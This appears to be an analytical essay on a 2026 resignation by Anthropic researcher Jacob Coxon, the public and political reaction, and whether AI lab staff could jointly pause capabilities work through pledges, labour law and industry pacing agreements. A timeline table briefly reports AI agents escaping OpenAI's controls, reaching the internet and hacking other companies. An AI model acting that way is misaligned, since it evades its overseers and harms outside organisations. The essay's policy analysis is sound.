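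Coxon had more success in getting people to speak. Hubinger and Marks backed him publicly while staying at Anthropic, and paddo reports that two members of OpenAI's safety staff said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which many people privately hold a view but keep quiet because they think they are alone or fear the consequences. Once a few speak, others find it easier to do the same, and the view can seem to spread quickly when people are only revealing what they already thought.

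If that is what happened, the week did more to inform outsiders about lab employees than to change the employees' minds. Most of the employees involved were safety staff. Coxon's former colleagues in pretraining said much less, though they could have told the public the most about whether his argument persuades people in that job.

Later in the autumn, far more staff stopped capabilities work without resigning. Anthropic arranged their transfers, though Coxon may have made some of them more willing to move.

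### Why did 173 million views follow?

The first post in Coxon's thread reached more than 100 million views overnight and over 150 million by September 10. It had 169 million on September 13 and 173 million on September 25, so nearly all the views came in the first five days. Leike's resignation post had received 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million.

X counts a view when the post appears on someone's screen, and can count the same person repeatedly, so the total is a poor guide to how many people read the thread or believed it. A poll by Blue Rose Research, reported in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), is a better sign of the public effect. It suggested that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. However, the poll measures attention, and someone can pay more attention to AI without believing Coxon.

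People have offered several explanations for the difference in reach:

- Hubinger's endorsement. According to paddo, one person's resignation is a claim, but when the head of alignment science agrees and gives a number, it becomes a disclosure.
- The incidents. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks the attack on Hugging Face had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong.
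- Anger about data centres. Lichtenberg notes that opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices.
- Planning. The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes.

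The last of these led Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, to describe an apparently coordinated effort to publicise the resignation. There was clearly some preparation, but giving a newspaper an early interview is ordinary practice, and plenty of carefully planned announcements go unnoticed. The preparation also has no bearing on whether Coxon's colleagues meant what they said.

Sharma, who left the same company seven months before Coxon, offers a rough comparison. He hadn't sought publicity, and his letter was affectionate and hard to summarise, while Coxon accused two named companies of gambling with people's lives. The incidents and most of the data-centre backlash also happened between the two departures. With so many differences, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

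Luck may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a false warning just as easily as a true one, so the size of Coxon's audience, 28 times that of Leike's, doesn't make his argument stronger.

### Politicians and chief executives

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Sanders had already been drafting that bill.

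It is tempting to credit Coxon with everything that came afterwards, but a lot had happened just before:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May to July | AI agents escape OpenAI's controls, reach the internet and hack other companies |
| Late July | OpenAI discloses the incident, and more than 1,100 lab staff sign Pacing the Frontier |
| August | METR's investigation shows that the incident was worse than people had thought |
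| September 6 or 7 | Pachocki warns that the world is unprepared |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing the frontier |
| By September 29 | The United States and China begin a dialogue on AI, and AI companies discuss auditing one another |
| By October 13 | Six AI companies sign an accord with the White House |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces its pretraining delay |

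The events up to August come mostly from a timeline by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and those of late September and October from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. In the week Coxon resigned, the UN's human rights chief called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety.

Some of the later events would probably have happened without Coxon. Cruz's remark and Amodei's comment to CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", were direct responses to him. His influence on the essay that Amodei published four days after the resignation is harder to judge. The essay addressed the same dangers, but Pachocki had made a similar argument before Coxon spoke, and Anthropic had already said that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. The resignation probably made the essay more urgent or changed how it was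 received, but it probably wasn't why Amodei wrote it. Coxon is unlikely to have caused the dialogue between the two rival powers, because governments rarely arrange one in three weeks.

Even where Coxon clearly had influence, he didn't always get the result he wanted. In his sixth post, he wrote that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. As paddo observes, they agreed about the danger but not about what to do. A chief executive who says that a departing employee is largely right makes the company look candid, and at that point Anthropic had given up nothing by saying so.

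### Critics and the backlash

Forlini complained that Coxon never said what people should do. He named no project that a regulator could shut down, and published no emails or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of spreading fear that would lead to terrible policy, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company.

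Krietzberg is right, and Coxon himself said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. The complaint about remedies is less fair, because a temporary ban is a remedy, though a vague one. Former staff may also be legally unable to provide the documents Forlini demands. Sharma said confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing two papers he had written at Anthropic about dangerous situations and internal accountability. Forlini also thought Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they would feel less pressure to prove everything.

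Others questioned how much Coxon could know. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a jibe from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon reported four months, and Bremmer's figure also ignores Coxon's time at OpenAI. But four months is still a short time to judge Anthropic, and Coxon had never worked on alignment, so his account of how pretraining researchers think is better evidence than his forecast of when humanity loses control.

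Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and blames the atmosphere inside the labs. But most people who worked there stayed, so if the atmosphere is to blame, it evidently doesn't affect everyone's behaviour in the same way.

Forlini also thought that Coxon had protected himself from accusations of hypocrisy by giving up his Anthropic shares. That is mostly true, but Coxon's OpenAI shares could still make him a lot of money. They don't obviously explain his conduct, since he criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic and the policy he suggested would hurt both companies.

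Political attacks on AI safety spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston, who runs a watchdog group critical of AI companies, used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts, sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling AI safety a "doomer cult" or linking it to the "woke left", and found a spike in each. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups funded by the industry, though some commentators had no known ties. Johnston chose accounts because they promoted these attacks, so the analysis shows who posted and when, but not how many people agreed with them. Amodei's essay came out in the same week and probably provoked some of the posts.

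President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". His administration was already hostile to regulation before Coxon resigned. A week earlier, it had won the support of the Group of 20 countries for guidelines favouring lighter regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. But the attacks may have made it harder for the next researcher to speak out, since that person can now expect strangers to search for embarrassing connections as well as millions of readers.

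### Joseph Rotblat and the bomb

People who want lab staff to quit sometimes point to Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He disliked the idea of an atomic bomb, but feared that Nazi Germany would build one first and thought that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

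The work continued without Rotblat. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, about seven months after he left, and dropped two on Japan the following month. He couldn't try to persuade his colleagues as he left, because he had agreed to say he was leaving for personal reasons. He moved into medical physics.

Rotblat's influence came much later. In 1955 he signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein that warned of nuclear war, and in 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately to discuss arms control. Historians generally give Pugwash some credit for discussions that helped lead to the partial test ban of 1963 and later treaties. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

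In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled why other physicists had stayed on the Manhattan Project. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. Some worried about their careers, and most were content to let others decide how to use their work. Lab employees today describe much the same motives.

But Rotblat left because the rival had dropped out, and a worried employee at Anthropic can't say that of OpenAI or the Chinese labs. By Rotblat's standard, someone who thinks a more reckless competitor is about to win might have a reason to stay. Coxon could also publicly explain his decision on the day he left, which Rotblat could not.

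The biggest difference is the time available. More than twelve years passed between Rotblat's departure and the first Pugwash conference, and the treaties came later, after both superpowers had built thousands of weapons. Nuclear arms control could begin after the bomb existed because having the bomb didn't itself end human control. If AI develops as Coxon fears, former lab staff will have perhaps a year or two to organise something similar, and it will have to work before the dangerous systems exist.

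Pugwash also depended on people who hadn't resigned. The 22 scientists at its first conference included Victor Weisskopf, who had stayed at Los Alamos until the bomb was finished, and Leo Szilard, who had worked on the project in Chicago and, while there, tried to prevent the bomb's use on Japan.

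## Could employees stop together?

Stopping together has a different effect from resigning alone, so the Anthropic capabilities researcher who would probably quit if enough people at other labs felt the same has good reason to wait for them. A lab that loses one researcher hires another, often from a rival, and may fall slightly behind in the meantime. If researchers at all the leading labs stop at once, every lab has the same vacancies and too few candidates to fill them, so none gains on the others. In the formula for one researcher's effect, r falls and the benefit from the employer's lead, h·b, drops out.

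Suppose all 500 capabilities researchers at the five evenly matched labs, 100 at each, stopped for a year. Even if the labs made up 80 percent of the lost work, everyone would get more than three and a half extra days to prepare. If each extra year of preparation lowers the risk by two percentage points, that would prevent 1.6 million expected deaths, or 3,200 per researcher. If the labs could make up only 40 percent, the figure would be 9,600 per researcher. By contrast, in the row of the earlier table that most favoured the employer, a researcher who left alone would have caused about 4,800 expected deaths by shrinking the employer's lead. So whether a researcher should stay could depend on whether the others leave, even if the researcher's beliefs about AI don't change.

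### Waiting for one another

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of waiting in a 1978 paper on threshold models of collective behaviour. He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, then the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

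If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, one person would break a window and nobody would be willing to join as the second rioter. The two crowds hold almost identical views, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob and the second as law-abiding citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

No capabilities researchers appear to have followed Coxon in resigning. We would expect this if hardly any of them would ever leave, but also if hundreds would leave once 20 others had. A resignation without followers is therefore weak evidence about whether people would act together.

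In the altered crowd, the two people with threshold 2 are each waiting for the other. If they agree to join at the same moment, each can count the original troublemaker and the other, and the riot spreads to all 100 as before. A conditional commitment lets people make such an agreement even if they have never met.

Rioters can see how many people have joined, whereas lab employees can see resignations and signatures but not how many others would have to stop before each colleague would. A former OpenAI employee thinks that very few people act on their own beliefs about what is risky to say, and that almost everyone watches what everyone else is watching. If so, 500 employees who are privately willing to stop would also need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the others are willing and knows that the others know it too.

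John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which later had 1,386 signers. The signers learned that many colleagues wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many would stop work to get it. The survey proposed in May 2026 as a first step towards a walkout could show this if it asked people for their thresholds and the results were published for each lab.

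### What would a pledge have to specify?

A conditional pledge works rather like crowdfunding, in which backers pay only if a project reaches its target. Here is one possible version, with invented numbers:

| Term | Possible rule | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Capabilities staff whose jobs an outside body has confirmed | Signatures from other departments wouldn't slow a training run |
| How many | 30 percent at each of four named labs | No lab should bear most of the loss |
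| Which work | Pretraining, reinforcement learning and automating AI research | A lab could move effort to any stage left out |
| Checking | Outside evaluators with access to staffing and computing records | Signers need to know that the others have stopped |
| End | When labs adopt a named safeguard, or after a year | Staff are more likely to sign something temporary |

The pledge should count each lab's signers separately. Anthropic supplied 47 percent of the launch-day signers of the July statement. If the pledge had a single total for all labs and the same people signed, Anthropic would lose far more of its staff than its rivals would, and anyone who thinks Anthropic is the most careful lab would have a good reason not to sign.

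Signers also take a risk before the pledge binds anyone, because an employer who saw the list could reassign or fire them. An independent organisation could publish only running totals and keep the names secret until every lab had its required number of signers.

Checking would be harder, because people can easily confirm that a colleague has resigned, but not that someone who still works at a lab has stopped doing a particular kind of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing some data that would help, especially figures on how a lab divides its computing power. But secrecy limits what outsiders can see. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,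 saying that the details could speed up other developers. An evaluator checking a staff pledge would often want the same kind of information.

Some people would sign and then not stop. The Free State Project, a plan for libertarians to move to New Hampshire, reached its target of 20,000 signatures in 2016. The signers had promised to move within five years, but by 2022 only about 6,000 people had. Lab employees would face a stronger temptation to stay, since each departure would make the remaining staff more valuable and their employers could offer them more money. If only 30 percent of signers are likely to follow through, organisers who need 100 people to stop would need to wait for more than 330 signatures.

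### OpenAI in 2023 and Google in 2018

AI staff have made one very successful joint threat. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a board member. Altman returned as CEO within five days of his dismissal.

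The staff had several advantages. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. The board could grant their demand overnight, and if it refused, it would be running an almost empty company. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale depended on the company surviving. Business Insider later reported that few employees had really wanted to work at Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. The threat worked anyway, because the board couldn't safely assume it was a bluff.

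Staff who threatened to stop capabilities work would have few of these advantages. No company has offered to hire them all for other work, and if they won, their shares would probably fall in value.

The Google case is a closer parallel, because employees objected to what their work was for. In 2018 more than 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

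Only about one employee in 20 signed, but meeting their demand would cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, less than 0.01% of its parent company's revenue the year before, although managers hoped it would lead to much larger contracts. The dispute was embarrassing, AI researchers were scarce, and Google could drop the project without affecting search or advertising.

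The victory was also limited. Other contractors, including Palantir, kept working on Maven. Google fired about 50 workers in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its principles. A company can take back a concession once the people who won it have left or lost their leverage, so staff who win a slowdown would need some way to enforce it later.

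A frontier lab can't give up capabilities work the way Google gave up Maven, because customers and investors are paying for the next model. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was talking about a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. The precedents are more encouraging for staff who want a lab to drop one dangerous project or accept outside checks than for staff who want it to stop improving its models.

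### Labs outside the pact

A pledge at four American labs would leave out every Chinese one, and perhaps xAI. This would not make it useless, but it would limit how much time it could buy. Suppose the American labs are nine months ahead and a walkout halves their speed while Chinese labs continue as before. China catches up after 18 months, in which the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress. The world has gained nine months before AI reaches that level. After that, a longer walkout would mostly decide who leads. (Chinese labs learn a good deal from American models, so they might slow down too, and the gain would be larger.)

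Amodei argues that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states could build AI first. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Sutskever says that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that a bad version could make things worse.

Staff in China could in theory sign too. In the 2025 argument over public statements, someone asked whether anybody had approached employees of DeepSeek or Alibaba about an alliance between labs, and there is no public sign that anyone has. China doesn't allow independent trade unions, and an engineer there who joined a foreign campaign to slow Chinese AI would take a far greater risk than an American would. A more practical solution is for the pledge to lapse if a lab outside it comes within, say, three months of the leaders. Signers would then not have to trust Chinese labs, though someone would have to measure how far behind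 those labs were.

### What the law allows

American labour law protects people who act together more than people who act alone. Most private-sector employees, whether or not they have a union, can protest with colleagues about pay or working conditions. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that a company had broken the law by firing seven workers who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

It is much less clear that this covers a protest about what a company makes. In 1953 the Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Another provision covers people who stop work because of abnormally dangerous conditions, but the danger must be at their workplace, and a risk to everyone on Earth doesn't fit that well. Even if losing their jobs isn't their main fear, lab staff might have a better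 case if they protested about the automation of AI research as a threat to those jobs, which is an ordinary labour complaint.

US labor law doesn't protect supervisors and managers, which probably excludes many of the senior researchers whose absence would slow a lab most. Workers who refuse part of their duties while still being paid generally lose protection, so jointly refusing particular projects could be riskier than a full strike. In most disputes, employers can permanently replace even lawful strikers. In Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, the law protects a strike only if a union calls it after a ballot and the dispute is about matters such as pay, conditions or jobs. About 300 DeepMind employees in London were reportedly trying to join a union in 2025, partly because Google had dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

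Companies face a different legal problem if they try to slow down together. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good motives are a poor defence. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court ruled that the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous. Benton thinks the technical means to hold AI progress at today's pace can be built, but that political will and legal protection are missing.

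Employees acting together over their own working conditions are largely exempt from antitrust law. A pledge meant to reduce the labs' output would be harder to classify, especially if executives signed it, as many did the July statement, because it might then look like an agreement between their companies. Organisers would therefore be wise not to include executives as signatories. The labs also could not lawfully help by promising not to recruit one another's staff to replace those who stopped work, since the Justice Department stopped Google, Apple and others from making such promises in 2010.

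Congress could solve the companies' problem with an antitrust exemption. Existing law also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, with some antitrust protection, and a willing administration might use this power for a pacing agreement.

### How long will staff have leverage?

A threat to stop work gives staff leverage only while the lab needs them. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI models could hardly program four years ago and were writing most of the leading labs' code by June 2026. Anthropic said in its October filing for its share sale that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Staff do more than write code, so Claude's share of research is more informative. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under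 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If half of Anthropic's researchers had stopped while the work led by AI continued, the company would have lost about 50 percent of its research in February and 37 percent in August. If Claude led 80 percent of the research, the loss would be only 10 percent. These figures probably understate the loss, since half as many supervisors may not be able to direct the same number of agents.

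Employees' leverage could rise for a while before it falls. According to the same filing, the code contributed per engineer each day had grown to more than 45 times its 2024 level. If an engineer who directs that much work leaves and nobody else understands the project, the lab may lose more than it would have two years ago. But the extra leverage lasts only while people's judgement is scarce, and judging by the February and August figures, it could become less scarce within months. If a pledge takes two years to reach its target number of signatures, the lab might no longer need the signers by then.

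Automation also makes it harder for staff to know how strong their position is. METR reports that both it and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence on how much AI is speeding up the company's work. Employees of other labs, who can't see the redacted evidence, know even less.

### The companies' own pacing plans

By late 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for agreements of their own. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

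1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that parts of the second would be "legally challenging" without government support. He thought pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous AI, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In November he suggested legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

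Altman and Brockman made OpenAI's proposal on November 30. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Altman and Brockman pointed out that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and argued that without shared rules careful labs would fall behind.

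Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, the score for predicting text that OpenAI had just published for its own models:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely fragments, so a lower score is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure.

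Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own scores four days later. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that a limit based on these scores would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which the scores don't measure. If employees pledged to stop only pretraining, labs would have the same incentive to do more reinforcement learning.

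The companies are at least negotiating in public, and on September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments together (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Having signed, xAI looks a little less likely to refuse every agreement. Getting all of them to accept a real limit would be much harder, as The Information warns in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, its report on Altman taking employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed.

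Staff pressure could plausibly help here, because employees would be demanding something the leaders of two labs have already endorsed. OpenAI employees could ask Altman where the first limit should be. Those at Google DeepMind and Meta could ask their own leaders to accept evaluators on Anthropic's terms. If a few job candidates can get rivals interested in a practice, as Amodei says, a few hundred current employees should have more influence. But employees can't grant an antitrust exemption or make China agree, and polite requests won't change much if their leaders are only talking about limits to look responsible.

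Employees might be more useful after an agreement to limit training runs than before it. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, and employees who own shares in their lab aren't independent. But the people who operate a training run are among the first to know that it will cross a limit, and the lab can't easily finish it if enough of them refuse to continue. A conditional pledge could therefore cover only runs that break the agreed limit. Signers would give up nothing while their employer kept its word, so many more people might sign it than a promise to stop all capabilities work. Signing would also be safer if Congress or California made the limit law. Refusing to work on such a run would then be refusing to break the law, and California already protects employees who do that.
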